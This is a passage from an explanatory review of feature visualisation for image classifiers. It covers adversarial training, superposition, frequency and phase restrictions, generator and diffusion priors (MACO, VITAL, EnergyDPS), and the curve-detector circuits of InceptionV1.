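If the noise reflects patterns that a network relies on, it should disappear when training prevents the network from relying on them. Adversarial training does roughly this. Before each update of the weights, the program searches for the small change to each photograph that increases the error most, and then trains the network on the changed photographs. In symbols, it looks for the weights that minimise the average of

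max L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the error and ε limits the size of the change.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared ResNet-50 networks trained in this way with ordinary ones. They set ε to 3, which is about 0.008 per value when spread evenly over 150,528 values. They then maximised single neurons in the last layer before the class outputs, starting from photographs or noise, without a regulariser.

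Images optimised for the ordinary network often still resembled the starting picture or contained abstract patterns that were hard to make out, while those for the adversarially trained network showed recognisable things such as stripes or red limbs. Optimising for the same neuron from different starting pictures produced the same motif, which also appeared in the test photographs that activated the neuron most.

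*Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports the same contrast. Even adversarial training that used less computation, with one search step per photograph instead of seven, produced clear patterns, though they were slightly less complex.

The effect extends to class outputs. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, maximised the class scores of an adversarially trained network and got fairly realistic pictures of ImageNet classes. The pictures had an Inception Score, which is higher when another classifier recognises the images confidently, of 259, against 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. But on a measure that compares generated images with real ones, where lower is better, they scored 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suspect that the pictures did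 well on the Inception Score partly because they are adversarial examples, which also raise the confidence of other networks.

Each search started from a random image with the average colours and pixel correlations of the photographs in its class, so some of the layout in these pictures may have come from those photographs rather than the classifier.

The comparison by Engstrom and colleagues shows that neither gradient ascent nor the design of the network makes noise inevitable. Both of their networks had the same strides and pooling layers, so checkerboard gradients cannot explain the difference in noise, which must come from the weights.

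Readable pictures from an adversarially trained network may not show what an ordinary network has learned, because the two networks are different. The adversarially trained network correctly classified 57.9% of normal ImageNet photographs, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. We would expect this drop if adversarial training removes useful patterns along with the noise, though it could have other causes.

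Engstrom and colleagues stress that their visualisation method adds no bias, whereas a regulariser makes it hard to tell what comes from the network. This is true of the search, but a preference for readable patterns still enters through the training. They also describe adversarial training as a way to impose a human prior, since people choose which changes the network should ignore.

It is also uncertain whether the pictures are readable because the features are closer to human ones. *MAGIC* (2022) mentions an alternative conjecture, that adversarial training keeps the gradients closer to the directions in which real images vary. If so, two networks might detect much the same things, but gradient ascent would still produce clearer pictures for the adversarially trained one.

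### Overlapping features

Work from 2025 and 2026 links the dispute to superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that this overlap may be the main cause of adversarial examples.

Suppose the direction for "dog snout" overlaps slightly with those of 50 other features, so that activating any of them by 1 raises the snout reading by 0.1. Photographs activate few features at a time, so the error normally stays small. But an image that activates all 50 by only 0.2 raises the snout reading by 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, without containing anything like a snout. Small effects add up inside the network just as tiny pixel changes do at the input, and this can happen at every layer.

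The hypothesis would explain why the patterns look like noise, since the 50 features may have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. It would also explain the result of Ilyas and colleagues, because the noise would consist of faint traces of features useful elsewhere. For feature visualisation, this suggests a position between the two readings, in which the noise has real content but much of it concerns features other than the one under study.

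The evidence is strongest for toy models. Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then restore them. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links superposition to adversarial vulnerability, using toy models and public data sets.

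Nobody can yet measure superposition directly in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to measure it indirectly in ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. The autoencoders reproduced a layer's activations more accurately when the network had been adversarially trained, which is consistent with less superposition. But Gorton and Lewis could not vary superposition in ResNet18 to see whether its vulnerability to adversarial examples changed, so the claim that superposition causes them in real networks remains untested.

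In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tested which features adversarial training removes, using the same kind of toy model with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones that stood for non-robust features. After adversarial training, the model had dropped exactly the 70 weak features at each of four levels of sparsity. At two of those levels, a model with ordinary training kept all 100 features.

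This fits the account by Ilyas and colleagues, but the set-up made the outcome likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the size of the attack depended on the whole input. By a rough calculation, an attack had a length of about 1 and a weak feature never exceeded 0.2, so the attack could easily overwhelm the feature. The model also had only to reproduce its input, not classify anything. Elimadi calls the set-up an approximation and proposes to repeat the test on real networks with sparse autoencoders.

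## How are recognisable pictures obtained, and how much of them comes from the network?

Adversarial training gives readable pictures by changing the network. For an ordinary network, researchers restrict the image search instead. *Feature Visualization* arranges these restrictions from weak to strong, on a spectrum that runs from unrestricted search to dataset examples.

| Restriction | Images that the search can reach |
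|---|---|
| None | Any image, usually static |
| Penalty on high frequencies | Any image, but fine detail lowers the score |
| Random transformations | Images that still activate the unit after a small shift, rotation or change of size |
| Learned prior | Images that a model trained on photographs can produce or treats as likely |
| Dataset examples | Existing photographs |

Stronger restrictions give more realistic pictures but make it harder to tell what the network contributed. If the restriction comes from a model trained on photographs of dogs, that model can add a tail or a lawn that has no effect on the unit.

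### Penalties and random transformations

A frequency penalty lowers an image's score more the more fine detail it has. One version adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of eight pixels that alternates between black (0) and white (1) gets a penalty of 7, while a row with one sharp edge in the middle gets a penalty of 1. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect, because it weakens fine patterns more than coarse ones.

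Both methods also discourage real edges. If the change from black to white takes four equal steps of 0.25 instead of one, the penalty falls from 1 to 0.25, so the search favours soft outlines even for a unit that responds to sharp ones. Some researchers switched to a bilateral filter, which smooths flat areas but preserves edges. Olah and colleagues call this a slight improvement.

With random transformations, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image a little before each step. The search then maximises the average activation over many versions of the image:

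x* = argmax E[ f(τ(x)) ],

where τ is a random transformation and E stands for the average. Suppose the weights of a linear unit alternate between +1 and −1 from pixel to pixel. An image with the same alternation excites the unit strongly, but after a shift of one pixel the activation is just as strongly negative. Over random shifts the average is close to zero, so the search gains nothing from this pattern. A smooth patch 20 pixels wide still covers 95% of its old position after the same shift. Fine texture can survive too, as long as the unit responds to it wherever it falls.

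### Different coordinates

The search can also store the image as a sum of waves, using the Fourier transform. Each wave has a frequency f, the number of times it repeats across the image. In photographs, coarse waves are much stronger than fine ones, and a wave's strength is very roughly proportional to 1/f. The program can therefore store a number z for each wave and compute the wave's strength as a = z/f, so that the stored numbers for a typical photograph are of similar size.

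This slows the growth of fine waves. If the activation rises with a at the rate g, it rises with z at the rate g/f. A step of plain gradient ascent adds ηg/f to z, and dividing by f again gives the change in the wave:

Δa = ηg/f²

For the same gradient g, a step changes frequency 50 only 1/2,500 as much as frequency 1. In practice the difference is smaller, because researchers usually use an optimiser called Adam, which divides each number's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. This cancels one of the two factors of f, so frequency 50 changes about 1/50 as much as frequency 1.

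Colours get similar treatment. In photographs, the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training set and chose coordinates that remove them. With only two colours, red and green, of equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, a search in the new coordinates turns a gradient of (1, 1), towards more of both, into a colour change of (1.8, 1.8). It turns a gradient of (1, −1), towards more red and less green, into a change of (0.2, −0.2). The search here changes brightness nine times as fast as hue, which helps it avoid garish colours.

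The new coordinates do not change which image has the highest activation, but they can change which local maximum the search ends in. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also restricts it. The pictures kept improving as the number of steps increased exponentially, so the search had not finished and might have ended in the same place as an ordinary one. But with all other restrictions switched off, the coordinates still seemed to reduce the noise.

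### The 2017 recipe

Most pictures in *Feature Visualization* combine the new coordinates with random transformations. The program stores the image as scaled waves with decorrelated colours, and then repeats the following for 2,560 steps:

1. It converts the stored numbers into pixels and pads the image by 16 pixels, which avoids artefacts at the border.
2. It shifts the image by up to 16 pixels.
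3. It rescales the image by a factor chosen at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. It rotates the image by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. It shifts the image again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. It crops the padding, computes the unit's activation, and updates the stored numbers with Adam at a learning rate of 0.05.

The only information this recipe takes from photographs is the correlations between three colours and the typical strength of each frequency. Neither contains any shapes, so if the result shows a dog's face, the face must have come from the network. The recipe can still affect how the face looks, for example by favouring smooth areas and natural colours.

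### Letting a generator draw the picture

A year before this recipe, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) tried a much stronger restriction in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. Their search changed the input of a second network, a generator, which then produced the image. The generator had learned to reconstruct photographs from their activations in a layer of CaffeNet, a minor variant of AlexNet. It was trained to make reconstructions that matched the photograph in both pixels and features, and that another network could not tell from real photographs.

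The generator's input, called a code, has 4,096 numbers. With G(y) for the image drawn from the code y, the search looks for

y* = argmax [ f(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ ],

with λ = 0.005. The gradient runs from the unit back through the image to the code, while both networks stay fixed. The program also keeps each number of the code within a range based on real photographs. The pictures looked far more natural than earlier ones, which raised the question of whether the natural look came from the unit or the generator.

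Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the generator alone determines what the pictures look like. They trained three new networks, each on 1,000 classes of normal ImageNet photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. For the first network, they cut the altered photographs into quarters and rejoined them in random order. For the second they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the images. They used the same generator to visualise all three networks. Pictures for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, while those for the normal classes often looked normal. The generator had never learned from altered photographs, so these differences must have come from the networks.

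A second test concerned pictures that failed to show a whole object. The picture for "school bus", for example, did not show a complete bus in a standard view. Only 2% of the training photographs in that class showed one, compared with 49% for "brambling", a bird whose pictures came out well. When the researchers moved the standard-view photographs from five such classes into separate classes and trained a new network, the pictures for the new classes showed whole buses and standing dogs.

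These tests show that the generator's pictures reflect what a network has learned, but the generator may also add or leave out details. It drew the faces of people and animals badly, so a picture without a face is weak evidence that the unit doesn't respond to faces. Picture quality also dropped for InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, whose designs differ from CaffeNet's, possibly because the generator suits only networks like the one used to train it. If so, comparisons between different designs would be unreliable.

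The pictures also lacked variety. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, nearly all of them were close-ups of a single plant against a green background. In a follow-up, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, wrote the search as a rule with three parts:

x ← x + ε₁ ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(y|x)/∂x + noise

The first part moves the image towards what is probable among photographs, the second raises the network's confidence in class y, and the third adds random noise of size ε₃ for variety. Earlier methods are special cases. Setting ε₁ and ε₃ to zero gives the unrestricted search, and Simonyan and colleagues' penalty on large pixel values amounts to assuming that pixel values follow a bell curve centred on zero.

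Nguyen and colleagues estimated the first part with a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove noise. If R(x) is its output for the image x, R(x) − x points roughly towards more probable images. They got the best results by applying the rule to the generator's code instead of the pixels. The new cardoon pictures were about as varied as random photographs of the class.

However, the old pictures closely resembled the nine photographs that activate the cardoon unit most. They showed more specifically what the unit responds to most strongly, though the new ones may be better pictures of cardoons in general. A large value of the weight ε₁ pulled the results towards generic images at the expense of the class. The best version set ε₁ to only 0.00001 and ε₂ to 1.

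### Fixing the strength of each wave

Generators became popular partly because the weaker methods worked badly on newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) that the 2017 approach fails on modern designs however many transformations one adds. They used that approach to make ten pictures for each of the 1,000 classes of a vision transformer. On average, these pictures contained much more fine detail than ImageNet photographs, while pictures from older networks such as VGG did not. The researchers suspect that slowing the fine waves is no longer enough in deep networks. This is plausible, because the coordinates let a fine wave grow whenever the gradient keeps pushing in the same direction.

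Their method, called MACO, rules out such growth. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes all magnitudes at their average over ImageNet photographs and changes only the phases φ:

x = F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)),

where r holds the fixed magnitudes and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image.

Changing the phases alone can produce shapes. Waves of frequency 1, 3, 5 and so on, with magnitudes 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, add up to sharp black and white stripes if they all start rising at the same point. With other phases, the same waves form ripples without a clear edge. Studies of perception suggest that people are more sensitive to changes in phase than in magnitude.

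MACO needs only two random transformations: a little added noise and a crop that keeps 25% of the image on average. It also averages the gradients over the whole run and uses the average to hide the parts of the picture that mattered least to the optimisation.

Fel and colleagues scored the pictures in three ways. Two measure how closely pictures of a class resemble real photographs of it, and MACO beat the 2017 approach on both scores for all three networks tested. The third is the share of pictures that another classifier assigns to the intended class, measured separately for six classifiers. For a ResNet, this share ranged from 82% to 97% across the six classifiers with MACO, and from 20% to 64% with the 2017 approach. For a vision transformer, the ranges were 48–84% and 25–62%.

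None of these scores directly measures how much of a picture comes from the network. The first two only measure realism. The third is more informative, because a picture that other classifiers recognise probably contains real evidence of the class. But adversarial patterns can also carry over from one network to another, and the other classifiers may recognise something that the original network barely relies on.

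The results of removing parts of the method on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, are more revealing. Realism is measured here by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike.

| Method | Average class score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 coordinates, no transformations | 12.4 | 312.5 |
| 2017 coordinates, with transformations | 3.2 | 259.0 |
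| MACO, no transformations | 11.7 | 324.5 |
| MACO, noise only | 8.2 | 299.2 |
| MACO, noise and crops | 5.1 | 208.1 |

More realistic pictures activated the class output less. With MACO, adding noise and crops reduced the distance to real photographs by about a third but more than halved the class score. Without these transformations, MACO scored slightly worse on realism than the 2017 coordinates, so fixing the magnitudes did not improve realism by itself. MACO leaves the phases of the fine waves free, so the search can probably still arrange them into patterns that activate the network without resembling anything.

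The lost activation may have come mostly from such patterns, in which case losing it does not matter for understanding how the network handles photographs. But some of it may have come from features that the restriction excludes. For instance, a channel that responds to fine wire mesh might need more fine detail than the average photograph contains. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture may have to depart from the natural spectrum, especially to reveal spurious features. Even so, in their study with 174 people, MACO's pictures helped participants predict the networks' responses better than the 2017 approach did.

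The choice of unit can matter as much as the restriction. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) used MACO to jointly maximise the six neurons that contributed most to a network's prediction for a photograph, then checked whether the network gave the resulting picture the same class. ResNet-50 did so for 92% of the pictures, but a vision transformer did so for only 11%. The transformer's share rose to 99% when they maximised features from a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. A poor MACO picture of a transformer may therefore result from maximising neurons rather than a more suitable unit.

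### Matching the features of photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) takes much more from photographs than MACO, which takes a single average spectrum. It optimises an image so that its activations inside the network are distributed like those of a set of reference images. For a class, the reference images are 50 random training photographs of that class. For an inner neuron, they are the 50 image patches, each from a different photograph, that activate it most.

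The program sorts the activations and compares them by rank, the largest with the largest and so on. Suppose a channel has activations of 5, 0, 4 and 6 at four positions of the generated image, and the sorted values, averaged over the references, are 0, 0, 1 and 6. The targets for the four positions are 1, 0, 0 and 6, so the squared errors are 16, 0, 16 and 0, and their average is 8. Reducing this error keeps one strong response and weakens the other two. Repeated eyes or snouts, which are common in pictures made by maximisation, therefore disappear unless the references contain them too.

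Sorting discards where a feature occurs in the image, so the parts of an object can end up in the wrong places. Görgün and colleagues mention a Persian cat with an unrealistic structure and difficulties with complex scenes such as an ambulance.

More fundamentally, the matching does not include the activation of the unit under study. A class label only determines which photographs serve as references. If most of them show grass, the picture may contain grass whether or not grass affects the class score. For inner neurons, the researchers therefore multiply each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributes to the neuron's response. This should remove grass from the picture of a neuron that detects beaks.

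They leave this weighting out of their standard class pictures. When they tried it on "agaric", a kind of mushroom, they concluded that the network relied only on the cap and its colour. They describe the choice as a trade-off, because a picture of a whole mushroom is easier to understand, but the weighted picture is more faithful to the network. A stem in the standard picture therefore shows what photographs of agarics contain, and may reveal little about how the network recognises them.

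The pictures were evaluated with both the visualised network and CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. The table gives the share of class pictures in which each model recognised the intended class.

| Method | ResNet-50: own network | ResNet-50: CLIP | ViT-L-32: own network | ViT-L-32: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 coordinates | 21.3% | 6.7% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 24.9% | 17.5% |
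| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 89.6% | 56.0% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – | 65.8% |

VITAL's advantage is large, but there is reason to be cautious about the low figures for MACO. ResNet-50 recognised only 29.4% of the MACO pictures made to maximise its own class scores, which is odd because the six other classifiers in the study by Fel and colleagues recognised at least 82% of the pictures from a similar network. The two teams used different settings and image sizes, and the scores seem to depend heavily on such details. In the tests by Görgün and colleagues, a larger image size made MACO's pictures easier for people to read but reduced ResNet-50's recognition rate to 2.1%.

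One test compared the optimised pictures with the 50 photographs that most strongly activate each of 90 inner neurons of ResNet-50. An area under the curve of 0.5 would mean that a picture activates the neuron more strongly than one of these photographs half the time. VITAL scored 0.56, MACO 0.26 and the 2017 coordinates 0.31. MACO and the 2017 coordinates both maximise activation, yet their pictures usually activated the neurons less than the photographs did, which again suggests that transformations and other settings limited the activation they could reach.

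Another experiment shows how much the references matter. Görgün and colleagues added 5, 10 and then 20 photographs from outside the class to the references. The share of pictures that CLIP recognised fell from 66.6% to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3%, while ResNet-50, the network being visualised, still recognised more than 99% every time. Since ResNet-50 kept recognising the pictures after their visible content had changed, its high recognition rate is weak evidence of where that content came from. A more direct test would keep the references fixed and change the network, as the experiment with cut-up photographs did for the generator.

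In the first of two user studies, 58 participants rated how well pictures fitted a class name, rated how well pictures of inner neurons fitted the image patches that most activate those neurons, and described pictures in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The typical description of its pictures scored more than 0.2 higher on text similarity to the true class name than with other methods.

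The second task favours VITAL, because participants compared its pictures with the kind of patches it had used as references. The other two tasks show that people recognise the class in the pictures, which is useful, but they would also recognise it in an ordinary photograph. In the second study, 42 people predicted which of two partly covered images would activate a neuron more. For inner neurons, they were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the 2017 coordinates. This study comes closer to testing whether the pictures reflect the network, though it covered only nine inner neurons and four classes.

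### Sampling with a diffusion model

Most of the methods so far look for a single best image. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that the best image can be untypical even if the prior is good. If every pixel value followed a bell curve around zero, for example, the single most probable image would be a uniform grey, yet practically no random sample would look like it. The paper proposes to draw samples from

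q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(βs(x)),

where p(x) is the probability of an image among photographs, s(x) is the unit's activation, and β sets the strength of the unit's influence. With β = 0, the samples are ordinary images. Suppose 90% of images activate a unit at 0, 9% at 2 and 1% at 4. With β = 1 the last group makes up about 26% of the samples, and with β = 2 about 84%. Of all distributions with the same average activation, q departs least from p, as measured by a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

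The method, EnergyDPS, estimates p with a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise step by step. At each step, the program predicts the finished image, computes the unit's activation for that prediction, and shifts the noisy image in the direction that would raise it. As in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, one part of the rule favours probable images and another favours the target. Because it needs many steps, EnergyDPS is slower and uses more memory than ordinary optimisation.

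The formula also shows what the prior can add to a picture. Suppose that the earlier channel, whose top photographs all show a dog with a tennis ball, responds only to the ball. If 80% of all photographs with tennis balls also contain a dog, then 80% of the EnergyDPS samples with tennis balls will too, because exp(βs(x)) is the same with and without the dog. EnergyDPS therefore reproduces the correlation in full, as a collection of photographs does. An unrestricted search would not favour adding a dog, because the dog does not raise the score.

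The team tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, a vision model from 2025, using features from a variant of the sparse autoencoder as units. They compared it with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model produce activating images. They tuned all three methods to reach similar activations so that the comparison of realism would be fair. QualiCLIP and NRQM measure image quality automatically. The last three columns give interpretability ratings from 1 to 4.

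| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | People | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

The ratings come from a pilot study with four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite. For each of 100 random features, the raters saw four pictures per method without knowing which method had made them. They described what the pictures had in common and rated how clear it was. EnergyDPS got the highest ratings from people and from both AI models, and the descriptions of its pictures were also slightly more consistent.

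The study used only four people, and it measured whether the pictures had a clear common theme, not whether that theme was correct. Diffusion models tend to produce recognisable objects anyway, but that alone does not explain the result, because DiffExplainer also uses a diffusion model and people rated it hardly better than MACO.

Pictures that activate a feature equally strongly can still show different things. In another experiment in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, the researchers added a second influence that pulled the image towards a fixed text prompt. As they strengthened it, the feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18, but the content of the pictures changed considerably. They therefore warn against mixing text prompts into the search. A prior trained on photographs could have a similar effect, and the researchers acknowledge that their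 own prior may favour natural-looking images over unnatural ones that matter to the model.

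## What have the pictures shown about how vision networks are organised?

The 2017 method takes no shapes from photographs, so it is suitable for surveying a whole network. *Feature Visualization* came with an appendix of optimised pictures for every channel of InceptionV1. Later researchers used these pictures to make first guesses about what each channel does and how the channels might fit together.

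### The catalogue of channels

Google's announcement of *Feature Visualization* describes a progression through the layers, from edges to textures, patterns, parts of objects and whole objects. The table below gives examples. Its descriptions of mixed3b, mixed4c and mixed5b come from *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) and are based on pictures of typical combinations of channels.

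| Layer | What the pictures show |
|---|---|
| conv2d0, the first layer | Edges and contrasts between colours |
| mixed3b | Textures and simple patterns |
| mixed4a, channel 97 | Several kinds of curved shape |
| mixed4a, channel 143 | Fur |
| mixed4c | Eyes, leaves, water |
| mixed5a, channel 9 | Balls of different kinds |
| mixed5b, the last block | Things close to the output classes |

In the catalogue, the pictures for later layers visibly contain larger and more specific things. The increase in size means little, because neurons in later layers depend on larger areas of the image anyway. The change from textures to eyes and balls is more informative.

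The five labels are an interpretation, and the layers do not match them neatly. The newsletter Dynamically Typed quotes an overview of InceptionV1's first five layers, which lists detectors for curves, spirals and eyes, and crude detectors for very small heads. The fur channel is in mixed4a, a later layer. The progression is therefore a tendency, with some parts of objects appearing early and some textures late.

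Google's announcement also claims that the network uses edges to detect textures, and textures to detect patterns. The pictures cannot show this, because they contain no information about how the channels are connected. Checking the claim requires looking at the weights.

Even the label for a single channel is only a guess. The first optimised picture for channel 143 showed two eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several dissimilar pictures for the channel. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur seemed a better label than a dog's head. Photographs that activated the channel broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

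Cataloguing features can also reveal ones that researchers would not have looked for. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen units in mixed3a that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. The researchers found this unexpected feature only by going through the early layers systematically.

### Ten curve detectors

The best-tested case is a group of ten units in mixed3b. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) argue in *Curve Detectors* that each of these units detects curves of a particular orientation. They chose curves because researchers disagreed about whether units have meanings people can put into words. Most researchers already accepted that first layers contain edge detectors, and curves are only slightly more complex than edges. Curves are also easy to draw, and these units are close enough to the input for researchers to trace their connections back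 to the pixels.

The optimised pictures for all ten units show curves, even when the researchers rewarded the search for producing different kinds of picture. This test was limited, but a unit that responded about equally to curves and something else would probably have yielded pictures of both.

A curve detector might also respond weakly to something unrelated, which its optimised picture would not show. This could matter a good deal, because weak responses are far more common than strong ones. *Curve Detectors* therefore relies mostly on evidence from other methods.

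One method was to sample photographs from the whole range of a unit's responses. For unit 379, which is active in about 11% of cases, the photographs with the strongest responses contained curves like the one in its optimised picture. Weak responses came from flawed curves, such as ones that were too flat. Responses near zero came mostly from straight lines or images without arcs. The most negative values, before the network replaced them with zero, came from curves rotated more than 45 degrees from the one in the optimised picture.

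Many of the top photographs showed clocks, so unit 379 might have been a clock detector. To find out which part of a photograph mattered, the researchers split the unit's weighted sum into its terms, each of which is the contribution of one unit in the previous layer. If an earlier unit has an activation of 50 and a weight of 0.4, it contributes 20. The researchers then computed an image that excites the earlier units in proportion to their contributions. For photographs that activated unit 379, these images showed curves. The list of contributions is the evidence, and feature visualisation only displays it as an image.

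Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated the unit. His four categories were curves, imperfect curves, curves of a clearly different orientation, and images without a curve. The categories corresponded well to different levels of activation, and images that strongly activated the unit almost always contained a curve.

Strong activations are rare, however. To judge how much they matter, the researchers multiplied each activation level by how often it occurs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 image patches activate a unit at 10 and five activate it at 300. The weak responses add up to 1,000 and the strong ones to 1,500, so five patches account for 60% of the unit's total output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of unit 379's output.

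This leaves 45% for images that Cammarata had not labelled as matching curves. The researchers attributed this to labelling errors and noisy images, and their contribution pictures revealed faint curves that he had missed. They call the unit a superhuman curve detector in such cases, which seems too generous. A contribution picture is made from earlier units that respond to lines and curves, so it may show a curve where the photograph contains only a vague hint of one. Having a second person label the same images could have shown how much of the 45% was human error.

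### Drawing curves and rotating photographs

Drawn curves are better evidence than photographs, because a drawing can contain a curve and nothing else. The researchers varied the orientation and radius of the curves and measured each unit's response. Some drawings raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its dataset average, and units responded most strongly to curves similar in orientation and curvature to those in the optimised pictures. Changing the colour had little effect.

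As a control, the researchers used angles to test whether the units responded to curves specifically or to any shape pointing the right way. A sharp corner caused some response where one of its sides lined up with the preferred curve, but the response grew as the corner was rounded off.

The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. This sensitivity, which the optimised pictures don't reveal, suggests that even these well-behaved units are vulnerable to the faint patterns behind adversarial examples.

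To see how the ten units relate to one another, the researchers rotated natural images and recorded every unit's response. Each unit responded most at one angle and less on either side, and as one unit's response faded, another's rose. The units are unevenly spaced, with some gaps wider than the 36 degrees that even spacing would give. Units that respond to curves at two orientations help fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports more curve detectors, found with sparse autoencoders.

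*Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity**, propose a simpler description of the whole group. They argue that all the curve units read from one continuous curve manifold, which here means a smooth set of activation patterns along which the orientation changes gradually. A simplified version shows the idea. Let θ be the orientation of a curve and θᵢ the orientation that unit i prefers, and suppose the unit's response is

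cos(θ − θᵢ) = cos θ cos θᵢ + sin θ sin θᵢ.

All ten responses are then weighted sums of the same two numbers, cos θ and sin θ. Real units respond to a narrower range of angles, which requires additional terms such as cos 2θ, and Fel and colleagues report such terms. On this account the ten pictures are correct, but they show ten points on a continuum, which would not be apparent from looking at them one by one.

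### Reading and rebuilding the curve units

None of this explains how the network detects curves. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) worked that out from the weights. The curve units in mixed3b build on simpler detectors for lines and edges, and on earlier curve detectors in mixed3a.

The earlier curve detectors respond strongly to one orientation and weakly to the opposite one, a flaw that the later ones lack. The researchers call the weak response an echo. Negative weights can remove it. Suppose one earlier unit responds at 10 to an upward curve and at 3 to a downward curve, while another does the reverse. A later unit that gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −0.3 gets 10 − 0.3 × 3 = 9.1 for the upward curve and 3 − 0.3 × 10 = 0 for the downward one.

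The researchers then set the weights of a small network by hand, without training, using the same core ideas. Its artificial curve units responded to drawn curves in roughly the same way as the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is strong evidence that the researchers understood the main steps, because a mistaken account of the algorithm would probably not have produced a working copy. The comparison used drawn curves, so it provides less evidence about the many weak responses to photographs.

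One could conclude from this evidence that the units detect curves, even without the optimised pictures. Cammarata and colleagues cite the pictures as evidence that curves cause the response, but the drawings show this at least as well. The pictures mainly saved time. The team writes that it understood the basics of these units at first glance, then spent months on a study it had expected to take a week.

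First impressions of a unit can also be wrong. Unit 406 in mixed4a looks like another detector of upward curves, but it also responds at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. Cammarata and colleagues think it is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, though they call this a judgement.

### Pictures as labels for a circuit

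A person can't interpret a weight of 0.8 from unit 57 to unit 212 without knowing what the two units respond to. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) addressed this problem by attaching an optimised picture to each unit. A user could then see that a floppy-ear detector was active and that this raised the probability of "Labrador retriever" or "beagle", rather than just that neuron 538 was slightly active.

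Researchers estimate the size of such an effect by multiplying a unit's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the class score rises with that activation. If the floppy-ear unit has an activation of 3 and the score for "beagle" rises by 0.4 for each additional unit of activation, its estimated contribution is 1.2. The estimate is exact only where the score depends linearly on the activation. Researchers take the label "floppy ear" from the picture, which doesn't affect the number, so a wrong label would produce a convincing but false explanation. With the first picture of channel 143, a user would have read that a dog's head raised the score when the cause was fur.

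Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, applied the same idea to the connections between units. They call a group of connected units a circuit and argue that its weights contain meaningful algorithms. In one example, a unit that responds to dog heads facing either way draws on separate units for left-facing and right-facing heads, which inhibit each other.

A small calculation shows what the inhibition does. Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. The circuit computes

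L = max(0, l − 0.5r), R = max(0, r − 0.5l), H = L + R,

where H is the final unit and the weights are invented. A clear left-facing head with l = 4 and r = 1 gives L = 3.5 and R = 0, so H = 3.5. A jumble of parts from both poses, with l = r = 2.5, gives L = R = 1.25, so H = 2.5. The total evidence is 5 in both cases, and a unit that simply added it up could not tell them apart. With inhibition, the final unit accepts either pose but responds less to a mixture of the two.

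The optimised pictures let researchers label the units that represent each direction a dog can face. Without these labels, the circuit would be a handful of positive and negative numbers. With them, researchers can use the weights to test the hypothesis that the final unit combines the two poses. If it does, it should have positive weights from both, and a strongly negative weight from either would make the hypothesis hard to defend. Testing the labels themselves requires photographs of dogs facing each way, because the weights cannot show whether the labels are correct.

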